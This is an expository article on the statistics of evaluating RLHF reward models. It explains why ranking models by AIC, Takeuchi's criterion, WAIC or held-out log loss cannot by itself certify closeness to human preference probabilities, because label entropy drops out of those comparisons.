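# Can ranking by information criteria show how close a reward model is to human preferences?

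## Reward models, choice probabilities and what a certificate would be

A reward model is a statistical model that scores the responses an AI system might give to a prompt. Developers fit it to choices people have made between pairs of responses, so that the responses people prefer score higher. They then train the AI system to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model replaces human judges because training involves far more responses than anyone could pay people to judge. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training a language model, a publicly available reward model supplied every reward in the RLHF stage. If a reward model's scores are far from matching what people would choose, the language model is trained toward the wrong responses.

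### How people compare two responses

A person sees a prompt with two responses and picks the one they prefer. The prompt and its two responses make up a comparison, written x, and the person's pick is a label. Some comparisons are easy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The other, which the person preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. Other comparisons are a matter of taste. In *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot, and asks which is better. People will presumably disagree about the poems, and a good reward model should predict what share of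 them prefers each one.

Methods of collecting labels vary a lot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with simulated robots and Atari games rather than text. Contractors were given a task description of one or two sentences and compared pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, taking three to five seconds over an average pair. They could also call the clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers left out the pairs that contractors couldn't compare.

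By contrast, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built at Nvidia with labels from more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. Three to five people judged each comparison. They chose among seven options, from "much better" on one side to "much better" on the other, plus "neither response is valid", and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not consult a language model. The team then dropped any comparison that at least one person had marked as having no valid response. For the rest, it kept the three labels that agreed most and dropped the comparison if those three lay more than two steps apart. The team released comparisons that averaged out to a tie but did not train the reward model on them.

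In *Model Projections in Model Space*, a paper on model selection in ecology, Ponciano and Taper (2019) call whatever produces the data the generating process. For a reward model, this process includes the people who label the comparisons, their instructions, the interface and how the comparisons were chosen. A change in any of these can change the labels even if nobody's opinions change. In Wang and colleagues' data, the labels for general, science and coding prompts cluster around a clear "better" for one response or the other, while the labels for multilingual prompts cluster around a tie. The team suspects that the two labelling companies trained their staff differently, though easier multilingual prompts could also explain it.

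For each comparison, the generating process has a choice probability p(x), the true probability that a random member of the labelling population picks the first response. If 70 people in every 100 would pick it, p(x) is 0.7. A value strictly between 0 and 1 needn't mean that anyone has made a mistake. The introductory book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments made under instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure, so two reasonable people may disagree. Nobody observes p(x) itself, and the dataset holds only one or a few picks for each comparison.

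### From scores to predicted probabilities

A reward model outputs scores, so developers need a rule for turning scores into probabilities. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the choice probability a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

q(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the first and second response, and q(x) is the predicted probability that a person picks the first. Suppose the scores are 1.305 and 0.900. The difference is 0.405, e^(−0.405) is about 0.667, and q(x) is 1/1.667, or 0.60. A difference of zero gives 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compared the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. They also assumed that people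 answer at random a tenth of the time, which keeps the predicted probability below 0.95 however large the difference is.

Each q(x) depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves q(x) unchanged, so a score of 1.305 means nothing by itself. People also don't have scores of their own on the same scale to check r₁ against. A reward model is therefore close to people's preferences only if q(x) is close to p(x). The Bradley-Terry rule is itself an assumption about how people choose. Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of the same course, calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

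To fit the model, developers usually take an existing language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and attach a small layer that outputs one number. The network scores both responses in a comparison, and the formula converts the scores into a probability for the response the person picked. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of this probability. With q(x) = 0.60, the loss is 0.5108 if the person picked the first response and 0.9163 if the person picked the second. An optimiser adjusts the network's parameters batch by batch to reduce the average loss, which amounts to maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices. Liu and colleagues point out that if the developers freeze the network and fit only the last layer, this becomes an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. A small language model such as LLaMA 7B has 4,096 of these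 features.

According to the RLHF Book, Lambert's online textbook, most developers train reward models for only one pass over the data because further passes tend to overfit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model for a single pass, which gave better results than the longer schedules it also tried.

### Log loss, label entropy and divergence

The average of these losses over the observed labels is the log loss, or cross-entropy, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It combines the model's error with the variety in people's choices, and one comparison is enough to separate the two.

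Keep q = 0.6 and suppose that p = 0.7. Over many people, 70% of the labels cost 0.5108 and 30% cost 0.9163, so

expected log loss = 0.7 × 0.5108 + 0.3 × 0.9163 = 0.6325 nats.

A perfect model, with q = 0.7, would do a little better. It still couldn't foresee which people will pick which response, so some loss remains. That remainder is the label entropy:

label entropy = −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.6109 nats.

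What the actual model loses beyond that is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the generating process to the model, or divergence for short:

divergence = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.0216 nats.

The last two add up to the first. They do so for any p and q, as long as q is neither 0 nor 1, because ln q equals ln p minus ln(p/q), and likewise for the other response:

−p ln q − (1−p) ln(1−q) = [−p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p)] + [p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q))]

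The left side is the expected log loss, the first bracket is the label entropy and the second is the divergence. Averaged over all comparisons, expected log loss still equals label entropy plus divergence. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only where q equals p. It is only loosely a distance, because swapping p and q changes its value, to 0.0226 in the example. Ponciano and Taper rearrange the same identity to write the divergence as a difference between two expectations, one of which involves only the generating process.

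In the example, label entropy makes up about 97% of the log loss. Its size depends on how divided people are, not on the model. On a comparison like the South African one, where p might be 0.98, the entropy is about 0.098 nats. If people split evenly over the goldfish poems, it is 0.6931 nats, and a perfect model has the same log loss as one that always predicts 50%.

### Three claims about closeness

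Suppose a developer has two reward models. On some comparison, model A predicts 0.5 and model B predicts 0.6. Someone could make any of these claims:

- B is closer than A.
- B is the closest of those tried.
- B is within d of the truth.

If p is 0.7, all of them hold, with d = 0.1. If p is 0.95, B is still closer than A, and still the closest of those tried, but it is now off by 0.35. Adding fifty models worse than B would make "closest of those tried" sound more impressive without bringing B any closer to p.

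Several models can be within d of the truth at once, including ones that lose the ranking. For example, when p = 0.57, A and B are both within 0.1 of the truth, so a developer who needs only that accuracy could use either.

Measuring a model's distance from the process that generated the data also requires different evidence from ranking it against other models. A fall in log loss on the same data suggests that a model has moved closer to that process. But Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, observe that the entropy of the true process is generally unknown, which makes it hard to know how much a model could still improve. Ponciano and Taper similarly write that comparing information criteria, the model-ranking scores that include Akaike's information criterion (AIC), "does not tell how good the best model is", and they propose a remedy.

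### What a certificate has to state

A certificate is an upper bound on the distance between p and q that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions. Only one of the three claims, "B is within d of the truth", can be a certificate, and only if the bound is guaranteed in this way.

An estimate of the distance, even a decent one, is weaker than a certificate. *Depth or Description?* (2026), a study of how a program should choose what information to gather, shows the difference in a simulation where the researchers knew the true probabilities and could check every result. In the harder part of the simulation, where the training data came from the wrong source, an estimate of the error from a held-out sample was too low for 208 of 540 policies. Treating that estimate as a certificate would have meant accepting four pairs of policies in the wrong order. A certificate with margins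 wide enough that all of them hold together with probability at least 0.95 covered 60 pairs in the same setting at the larger sample size, and all 60 were in the correct order.

Anyone who issues a certificate for a reward model has to specify which distance it bounds. Two candidates are the divergence and the squared gap, which is the average of (p(x) − q(x))² over comparisons. The two can rank errors differently. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, the squared gap is 0.01 and the divergence is 0.0216; with p = 0.05 and q = 0.001, the squared gap falls to 0.0024 but the divergence rises to 0.148. A bound on the divergence also bounds the squared gap, because the divergence in nats is always at least twice the squared gap. A bound on the squared gap does not bound the divergence, which grows without limit as q approaches 0 while p stays fixed above 0.

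The certificate must also specify whose preferences it covers. A bound for the software engineers who labelled Nvidia's coding prompts, for example, doesn't cover beginners. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists the decisions that designers make here: whom to recruit, what qualifications to ask for, whether to remove people who give too many unexpected answers, and how to combine several people's labels. These decisions change what the reward model learns to predict. If 70% of people would pick the first response and the designers record only the majority verdict of three, the recorded label favours the first response 78.4% of the time, so a model that fits those labels perfectly overstates how many people prefer it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human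 preference".

Both distances are averages, so they depend on the distribution of comparisons as much as on the population. *Rufus-Air* reports that its reward model struggled to judge responses consistently on the complex prompts of one public dataset, and that the final training run used prompts from another. The responses in that run came from the language model being trained, not from either dataset, so a bound for a dataset's own pairs wouldn't automatically apply to them.

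Any bound from a finite sample can be false by chance, and a 95% confidence level means that the method gives a false bound at most one time in twenty. If someone certifies twenty models separately, on independent samples, the chance that all twenty bounds hold could be as low as 36%. This is why the margins in *Depth or Description?* must all hold at once.

Finally, a certificate would rest on assumptions. It might require that the labels come from people who chose independently, or from the same process that the certificate describes. The bound might also rely on the Bradley-Terry rule, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the rule's assumptions often fail in practice. A class of models is misspecified if no setting of the parameters reproduces p(x), and a guarantee that assumes a correct model then no longer holds. Ponciano and Taper regard misspecification as normal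 in science.

A complete certificate might state that, with probability at least 0.95, the squared gap between the reward model and the choices of adult English-speaking users is at most 0.01 on average over comparisons sampled from last month's conversations. It would also state that this bound assumes the labels come from independent random members of that population.

Developers can rank reward models by log loss and by criteria such as AIC. Can such a ranking, or the data behind it, show that the top-ranked model is within some stated distance of people's choices? If not, what else would someone have to measure or assume?

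## How Akaike's criterion ranks models and which term it leaves out

Hirotugu Akaike published his criterion in 1973, when computers could fit many versions of a model to the same data but statisticians had no general way of choosing among them. A program could search every subset of 20 or 30 variables in a regression, for example, but choosing by likelihood alone would always favour the full set, because an extra parameter never makes the best fit worse. Other criteria from those years worked well for linear regression but not for more complicated models, as de Leeuw (2011) explains in *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*. Akaike proposed estimating each fitted model's divergence from the generating process and choosing the model with the smallest. He could do this without knowing the generating process because he left out the part of the divergence that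 is the same for every model.

### Sgg and Sgf

Akaike had a shorthand for the two averages whose difference is the divergence: g is the generating process, f is the model, and S stands in for an integral sign. For a reward model the averages are

Sgg = average of ln p(label)

Sgf = average of ln q(label)

p(label) is the true probability of the label a person gave, and q(label) is the probability the model predicted for it. Sgg and Sgf are both averages over labels from the generating process, so Sgg is the negative of the label entropy and Sgf is the negative of the expected log loss. The divergence is Sgg − Sgf. In the earlier example with p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, Sgg is −0.6109 and Sgf is −0.6325.

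Only Sgf depends on the model. If A and B are two models of the same process, Sgg drops out of the difference between their divergences:

(Sgg − Sgf for A) − (Sgg − Sgf for B) = (Sgf for B) − (Sgf for A)

In *Model Selection and Multimodel Inference*, Burnham and Anderson (2002) take a known generating process, a gamma distribution (a lopsided curve over the positive numbers), and approximate it with four other curves.

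| Approximating curve | Divergence | −Sgf |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.046 | 3.456 |
| Inverse Gaussian | 0.060 | 3.470 |
| Lognormal | 0.672 | 4.082 |
| F | 5.746 | 9.155 |

Every entry in the last column exceeds the divergence by 3.410, the entropy of the gamma distribution, so the order of the curves and the gaps between them are the same in both columns. But the F curve is about 124 times as far from the truth as the Weibull curve, which is nearly right, and a reader couldn't work out either fact from their entries in the last column, 9.155 and 3.456.

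### Why a fitted model's log loss is too low

Sgf is also an average over the generating process, so a developer has to estimate it from a sample. The obvious estimate, minus the log loss on the labels used to fit the model, is too high because the fitting procedure chose the parameters to suit those labels. Akaike wanted to estimate the average log probability that a model fitted to one sample gives to the labels in a fresh sample.

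A model with one parameter can illustrate the problem. Suppose a developer ignores the content of the responses and fits only the overall probability that people pick the first one. The true probability is 0.70, but 75 of the 100 labels in the sample favour the first response, so the fitted value is 0.75.

| Log loss | Fitted value, 0.75 | Best value, 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| On the 100 labels | 0.5623 | 0.5685 |
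| On fresh labels, on average | 0.6173 | 0.6109 |

The developer sees 0.5623 and should expect 0.6173 on fresh labels. That shortfall of 0.0549 has three sources:

- Fitting gain: on the 100 labels, the fitted value beats the best value by 0.0062.
- Luck of the sample: even the best value does better on these labels than it would on average, by 0.0424.
- Estimation loss: on fresh labels, the fitted value does worse than the best value by 0.0064.

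*Information Criteria for Non-normalized Models* (Matsuda, Uehara and Hyvärinen, 2019) uses the same decomposition for models with any number of parameters. Luck averages to zero over repeated samples because the best value doesn't depend on the sample. The fitting gain and the estimation loss don't average to zero, because neither can be negative. The fitted value has the lowest possible log loss on its own sample, and the best value has the lowest possible expected log loss.

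### One unit per parameter

Near its lowest point, a smooth loss curve is approximately a parabola. Moving a parameter slightly away from the minimum therefore raises the loss by about

½ × curvature × (size of the move)²

In the example, the curvature of the expected log loss at 0.70 is 1/(0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.76. The average squared error of a share estimated from 100 labels is 0.7 × 0.3/100, or 0.0021. Half the product is 0.005, which is 1/(2n) for n = 100 labels. The factor 0.7 × 0.3 cancels, so the result is the same for any true share. When the loss is more sharply curved, a given error increases it more, but the parameter can also be estimated more precisely, and the two effects cancel exactly.

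This calculation gives an average estimation loss of about 1/(2n). The average fitting gain is about the same, because the loss on the sample has nearly the same curvature and the distance between the two values is the same. Together they make the log loss on the fitted data too low by about 1/n on average, or k/n with k parameters.

Cavanaugh and Neath, in *The Akaike information criterion*, prove the general result with two Taylor expansions. One expands the sample's log-likelihood around the fitted parameters, and the other expands the expected log-likelihood around the true ones. The linear terms vanish because each expansion starts from an optimum. Each of the remaining quadratic terms approaches a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom as the sample grows, and the average of such a variable is k. They work with minus twice the total log-likelihood, so the two contributions add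 up to 2k:

AIC = −2 × (maximised log-likelihood) + 2k = 2n × (log loss on the fitted data) + 2k

On the log-likelihood scale, the correction is one unit per parameter. Akaike multiplied everything by −2 because minus twice the log of a likelihood ratio was already a familiar statistic. Multiplying by −34 would give the same ranking, as Burnham and Anderson remark. But a developer can't change the 2 in front of k without also changing the 2 in front of the log-likelihood, because k is an estimate of a bias. On 10,000 comparisons, an extra parameter improves AIC only if it lowers the average log loss by more than 0.0001.

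Dividing AIC by −2n gives an estimate of Sgf per comparison. Ponciano and Taper note that popular texts in wildlife ecology often divide by −2 instead. This doesn't change the ranking, but the result grows with the sample size, so it no longer estimates the strength of the evidence per observation.

### The unknown dimension of the truth

Akaike's original derivation was more geometrical and involved another unknown besides Sgg. He assumed that the generating process belongs to a large family of models with L parameters, and that each candidate is a restricted version with only k free parameters. Near the true process, twice the divergence is approximately a squared distance, so he could apply Pythagoras' theorem.

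Imagine the candidate's possible settings as a flat surface that doesn't quite reach the truth. The squared distance from the fitted candidate to the truth is the squared height of the truth above the surface plus the squared error made in locating the point directly beneath it. Akaike couldn't measure the height, but he could relate it to something closer to the data: the likelihood ratio between the fitted candidate and the full family, also fitted. After he replaced the estimation errors with their averages, k for the candidate and L for the full family, he had

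n × (squared distance) ≈ 2 × (log-likelihood of the fitted full family) − L − 2 × (log-likelihood of the fitted candidate) + 2k

The last two terms are AIC. The first two are unknown because they depend on the form of the truth and on L, which may be infinite. But every candidate fitted to the same data shares them, so they cancel when candidates are compared. Together, the first two terms estimate 2n × Sgg, because fitting L parameters inflates twice the log-likelihood by about L, and subtracting L corrects for this.

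### When the ranking is valid

The term cancels only if every candidate is fitted to the same data. Burnham and Anderson note that AIC values aren't comparable between a model fitted to 140 observations and a rival fitted to the 133 left after deleting seven outliers. This mistake would be easy to make with preference labels. A team that discards the comparisons on which its labellers disagreed most will usually lower the label entropy, and with it the log loss of any decent model, without improving the model. The labels must also take the same form. A likelihood for seven options, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", can't be compared directly with a likelihood for a choice between two.

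The correction of one unit per parameter also assumes a large sample. According to Cavanaugh and Neath, when the number of parameters k is around half the number of observations n, the correction is often much too small, and AIC may favour large models that are further from the truth than smaller ones. Burnham and Anderson recommend a corrected version, which adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to AIC, when there are fewer than about 40 observations per parameter. For 100 parameters and 1,000 observations, the added term is 22.5. By their rule, a logistic regression on the 4,096 features of a small language model would need more than 160,000 comparisons before plain AIC was safe to use.

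The parabola argument requires a regular model. Small changes in the parameters must change the predictions smoothly, the data must identify one best setting, and the estimates must be roughly normally distributed around it. *Estimation, Inference and Model Selection for Jump Regression Models* (Grønneberg, Hermansen and Hjort, 2014) studies curves that stay flat and then jump. Estimates of where a jump occurs converge to the true location at rate n instead of the usual √n, and their errors aren't normally distributed. Akaike's reasoning leads to a different formula for these models. Neural networks also need separate treatment, because the data don't identify a single best setting for them.

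Finally, the simple penalty requires candidates near the truth. Cavanaugh and Neath assume in their proof that the candidate contains the process that generated the data, possibly with extra parameters. Akaike's condition was looser. The interesting models are, in de Leeuw's phrase, "not too false", meaning that n times their divergence is about as large as the number of parameters in the full family. A candidate whose error stays fixed will violate this condition once n is large enough. But Cavanaugh and Neath also describe a separate large-sample result under which AIC selects the candidate that predicts new data best, even when no candidate is correct.

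### What Takeuchi's version changes

The offsetting in the one-parameter example depended on the data being exactly as noisy as the model implied. In 1976 the statistician Kei Takeuchi derived the penalty without assuming that a candidate contains the true distribution, and replaced k with the trace of a matrix product, tr(IJ⁻¹). J is the average curvature of the loss at the best parameter setting, and I measures how much the slope of the loss varies from one label to the next. If the model is correct, I equals J and the trace is k. With one parameter, the trace is I divided by J.

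Consider a reward model whose score differences are fixed and which can only multiply them by one fitted number. On half the comparisons the difference is 1, and 90% of people pick the response with the higher score. On the other half the difference is 3, and only 60% do. The model is badly misspecified because it has to be more confident on the second half, where people agree less. The best multiplier is about 0.30, which predicts that 57% of people will pick the higher-scored response on the first half and 71% on the second. Takeuchi's penalty counts the one parameter as 1.17 where Akaike's counts it as 1, which raises the criterion by 0.34 units. The model's divergence is 0.144 nats, which on 10,000 comparisons comes to nearly 2,900 units of the criterion. The more careful penalty therefore reflects very little of the model's error. It improves the estimate of Sgf but does not affect Sgg.

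The penalty can also be close to k in more realistic cases. Commenges, Sayyareh and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating a difference of Kullback-Leibler risks using a normalized difference of AIC*, simulated a misspecified logistic regression with four parameters and found a trace just below 4. Takeuchi's version is also harder to use, because it requires estimating both I and J. With 20 parameters, each is a table of 400 numbers, and errors in them can destabilise the ranking. Matsuda and colleagues recommend plain AIC unless the model is badly misspecified, and Burnham and Anderson would use Takeuchi's version only with very large samples. They argue that where the penalty is most wrong, the model's poor fit usually dominates its score.

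The Bayesian information criterion replaces Akaike's 2k with k times the logarithm of n. This can change which model ranks first, but the criterion still leaves out Sgg.

### Two reward models, 400 units apart

Suppose a developer fits reward models A and B to the same 10,000 comparisons. They have the same number of parameters, few enough that k/n is negligible. A's log loss is 0.60 and B's is 0.58. The difference in AIC is

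2 × 10,000 × (0.60 − 0.58) = 400

This gap is very large by the usual standards. Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb is that a model has essentially no support if its AIC is more than 10 units above the best model's.

How much closer B has come to people's choices depends on the label entropy, which the developer doesn't know.

| Label entropy | A's divergence | B's divergence | Share of A's divergence that B removes |
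|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.01 | two thirds |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 5% |

The log losses, the AIC values and the difference of 400 are identical in both rows. If every comparison were equally divisive, a label entropy of 0.57 would mean that about 74% of people prefer one response. A would predict 63% and B 68%, so B would be six percentage points off. With an entropy of 0.20, about 95% of people would prefer one response, while A would predict 55.5% and B 57%. A developer could catch an error this uniform by counting how often people pick the favoured response, but AIC doesn't include that count.

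On a rough scale suggested by Commenges and colleagues, divergences of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 are negligible, small, moderate and large. The 0.02 difference between A and B is therefore moderate in either case, while B's own divergence could be moderate or far beyond large. Even in the second row, B predicts labels better than A by 0.02 nats per comparison, which could matter to anyone who has to use one of them, though it isn't evidence that B is good. Ponciano and Taper therefore go too far in arguing that differences in AIC become essentially meaningless when every candidate is very far from the truth.

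AIC is the standard tool for choosing models in ecology, where researchers often seem to mistake the top-ranked model for a good one. Mac Nally, Duncan and colleagues, in *Model selection using information criteria, but is the "best" model any good?*, report that as editors and reviewers they have seen many submissions with no check of the top-ranked model's quality. Wheatcroft (2020), in *Assessing the significance of model selection in ecology*, also argues that a ranking needs to come with an assessment of absolute fit. Researchers disagree about whether the term AIC leaves out, the entropy of the generating process, can be estimated. Commenges and colleagues maintain that it can't be estimated correctly, so they estimate only differences between models. Ponciano and Taper propose estimating it directly from the data, without assuming a form for the generating process, and combining that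 estimate with the divergences among the candidates.

### The difference has sampling error too

The 0.02 is an estimate, and a different sample of 10,000 comparisons would give a slightly different figure. Commenges and colleagues show how to calculate its uncertainty from the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models assigned to each observed label. The standard deviation of these logs, divided by √n, is the standard error of the difference per comparison. Much of the sampling variation affects both models alike and cancels, so the difference can be far more precise than either model's log loss.

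Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.003 and a 95% interval for B's advantage runs from about 0.014 to 0.026, so B is almost certainly closer than A. With only 500 comparisons and the same two log losses, the standard error is 0.0134 and the interval runs from −0.006 to 0.046, so A could be the closer model. Yet the difference in AIC is 20, twice the rule of thumb's threshold for dismissing a model. Burnham and Anderson warn that the rule works best for nested models, where one candidate is a special case of the other, and that the thresholds may need to be higher elsewhere. They would need to be much higher in this example, because chance alone gives the AIC difference a standard deviation of about 13.

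Commenges and colleagues tested their interval in a simulation where one logistic model was correct and the other replaced a continuous variable with three categories. With 250 observations, the wrong model had the better AIC in about 12% of samples. The 95% interval missed the true difference in 4.5% of samples, close to the intended 5%, but it excluded zero in only 20%. With 1,000 observations, it excluded zero in 51% of samples, and in all of those it favoured the correct model.

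These calculations assume independent observations. Burnham and Anderson give the example of Canada geese, which often mate for life. A pair behaves almost like a single animal, so counting both birds overstates the evidence. Counting many comparisons judged by one person could overstate it in a similar way. For count data, they divide the log-likelihood by an inflation factor, usually between 1 and 4. A factor of 4 would reduce the difference between A and B from 400 to 100 and double its standard error per comparison.

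### Akaike weights

Researchers often convert AIC differences into numbers that look like probabilities. Let Δ be the amount by which a model's AIC exceeds the lowest AIC in the set. The model's Akaike weight is

w = e^(−Δ/2) / (sum of e^(−Δ/2) over all the models in the set)

The weights add up to 1. Burnham and Anderson give an example with seven models whose differences are 0, 1.2, 1.9, 3.5, 4.1, 5.8 and 7.3. The top-ranked model has a weight of 0.431 and the second has 0.237, so the evidence for the first is less than twice as strong. They interpret a model's weight as the evidence that it is the closest of the set, given that one of the set must be.

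For the two reward models on 10,000 comparisons, A's weight is about e^(−200), or roughly 10^(−87), and B's is effectively 1. B's weight would be the same whether its divergence were 0.01 or 0.38, because the formula uses only differences in AIC, and Sgg cancels out of those. If both models were worse by 0.05 nats per comparison, each AIC would rise by 1,000 and the weights wouldn't change.

A weight near 1 can also exaggerate the evidence for the ranking itself. With 500 comparisons, B's weight is 0.99995, but if the two models were equally close, B would still lead by at least 20 units in about 7% of samples.

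Ponciano and Taper object that the weights are Bayesian posterior probabilities with an unstated prior. They say this prior multiplies a model's initial plausibility by √n/e for each extra parameter. With 10,000 comparisons that is a factor of about 37, which heavily favours larger models. Burnham and Anderson instead interpret the prior as giving every fitted model an equal chance of being the closest in the set, without assuming that any of them is true. The dispute doesn't affect the comparison between A and B, because they have the same number of parameters.

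Ponciano and Taper's other complaint applies to any set of models. Each model added to a group of similar models increases that group's share of the total weight, whatever the data. If the developer added an exact copy of B to the set, B's weight would fall from 1 to 0.5, although its predictions and its distance from people's choices would not change.

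## Ranking reward models by likelihood in practice

AIC is no use for ranking reward models made by fine-tuning every parameter of a large language model, because the penalty is far larger than the likelihood term. LLaMA 7B has about 7 billion parameters, and fitting all of them to 10,000 comparisons adds 14 billion to AIC. A model that always predicts 50% has no fitted parameters, and its AIC is 2 × 10,000 × 0.6931, or 13,863. It would therefore rank above the large model even if the large model predicted every label perfectly. The small-sample correction breaks down too, because its denominator, n − k − 1, is negative when there are more fitted parameters (k) than comparisons (n). Two reward models that come from the same language model have the same number of fitted parameters, so AIC ranks them by log loss on the labels used to fit them. That favours whichever model has memorised more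 of those labels.

Parameter counting does work for some other uses of the Bradley-Terry model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes a public leaderboard that gives each of 130 chatbots a single score, based on more than 1.7 million comparisons. That is about 13,000 comparisons per parameter, far above the usual minimum of 40. In a preference dataset, by contrast, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so a reward model has to predict its score from the text.

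### Why the parameter count is the wrong penalty

Akaike's penalty of one unit per parameter relies on each parameter giving the model a separate way to fit noise. Suppose a reward model computes the difference between two scores as a × b × (difference in length), where a and b are both fitted. The predictions are the same with a = 2 and b = 3 as with a = 1 and b = 6. The data can determine only the product, so the right penalty is one unit, but AIC adds two. If length has no effect on people's choices, the best settings are all those with a = 0 or b = 0, which form two crossing lines on a graph. A parabola with a single lowest point can't approximate the loss where they cross.

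Statisticians call such models singular. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) explains that neural networks are singular partly because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged. Reward models have a further redundancy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to both responses' scores doesn't affect the Bradley-Terry probabilities. So a network could use millions of parameters to compute such a quantity without changing the likelihood.

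*On the interplay between noise and curvature* (2019) notes that a deep network's loss has close to zero curvature in most directions, and that the number of parameters poorly predicts the gap between the loss on fitted data and on new data.

A single pass through the data also usually ends before the likelihood reaches its maximum, so the slope terms that vanish in Akaike's derivation remain. Stopping this early gives the model less opportunity to fit noise than the formula assumes.

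### Takeuchi's correction and WAIC

Takeuchi's penalty, tr(IJ⁻¹), replaces the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. But it requires dividing by the curvature J, which is close to zero in many directions. Researchers therefore ignore the flattest directions or add a small constant to every curvature. This choice can change the penalty a lot. If the slope in one direction has a variance of 0.001 and the curvature is 0.0001, that direction contributes 10 effective parameters. Adding 0.01 to the curvature reduces that to about 0.1.

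An exact calculation is also impractical. Naganuma and colleagues estimate that it would take about 200 terabytes of memory for ResNet-8, a small image classifier. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a single curvature matrix would take up about 200 million terabytes at four bytes per entry. Naganuma and colleagues instead tried approximations, such as keeping only the diagonal of each matrix, and trained more than 5,000 image classifiers to test them.

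The estimated penalty correlated well with the gap between training and test loss when the networks were close to the neural tangent kernel regime. In this regime, a network is so wide that its internal features barely change during training, and it behaves much like a linear model. The correlation disappeared outside the regime. For one small three-layer network, even the exact penalty was higher where the gap was smaller. Having many more parameters than data points makes the regime more likely but doesn't guarantee it. None of the experiments involved reward models.

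A correlation is also not enough for a ranking criterion, because the criterion adds a penalty to a log loss, and the penalty has to be the right size in nats. In some of the small experiments, the approximations put the models in the right order but gave the wrong values.

Sumio Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) was designed for singular models. It uses many parameter settings, drawn from the posterior, which is the distribution of plausible settings given the data. In the per-label form comparable to log loss,

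WAIC = average over labels of [−ln(mean predicted probability) + variance of ln(predicted probability)]

The mean and variance are over the sampled settings. Suppose three settings give an observed label probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The mean is 0.6, so the first part is 0.5108. Adding the variance of the three logarithms, 0.0189, brings the label's contribution to 0.5297. Settings that make identical predictions add nothing to the variance, so redundant parameters add no penalty.

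*Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010) connects WAIC to leave-one-out prediction in large samples, including for singular models. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) relates WAIC to WBIC, Watanabe's version of the Bayesian information criterion. WAIC is hard to use in practice because it requires many sampled parameter settings, and ordinary training produces only one. Naganuma and colleagues consider the computation needed to draw many samples prohibitive for large networks. They mention an approximation by Okuno and Yano that takes less computation and needs only the slopes of the loss. WAIC also evaluates the averaged prediction of all the sampled settings, whereas a developer would normally use a single trained network.

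Like AIC, both criteria estimate expected log loss, not divergence.

### Held-out log loss

A developer can estimate the same quantity more simply by keeping some comparisons out of training and calculating the log loss on them. This needs no penalty, because the model was not fitted to those labels. It works for singular models, models that stopped training early, and models with private parameters. During a single pass through the data, the loss on each new batch is a held-out loss if the developer records it before updating the parameters.

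When a dataset is small, setting labels aside for testing can leave too few to fit the model well. Ten-fold cross-validation uses every label for both fitting and testing. A researcher splits the data into ten parts, fits the model ten times, leaving out a different part each time, and averages the losses on the parts left out. In large samples, Takeuchi's criterion is equivalent to cross-validation that leaves out one label at a time.

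Held-out log loss still has sampling error, and using the same comparisons to choose among many models reintroduces some of the optimistic bias that holding them out removed. If twenty equally good models had losses with independent errors and a standard error of 0.0067 nats each, the one with the lowest measured loss would appear about 0.012 nats better than it is, on average.

The label entropy is also unknown here, and it depends on what information the comparison includes. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a die roll, which is random to an observer who knows nothing about the throw but predictable to one who has measured every movement. Suppose half of all labellers always choose the shorter response and the other half always choose the longer one. The label entropy is 0.693 nats if the model's input contains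 only the responses, and zero if it also includes the labeller's group.

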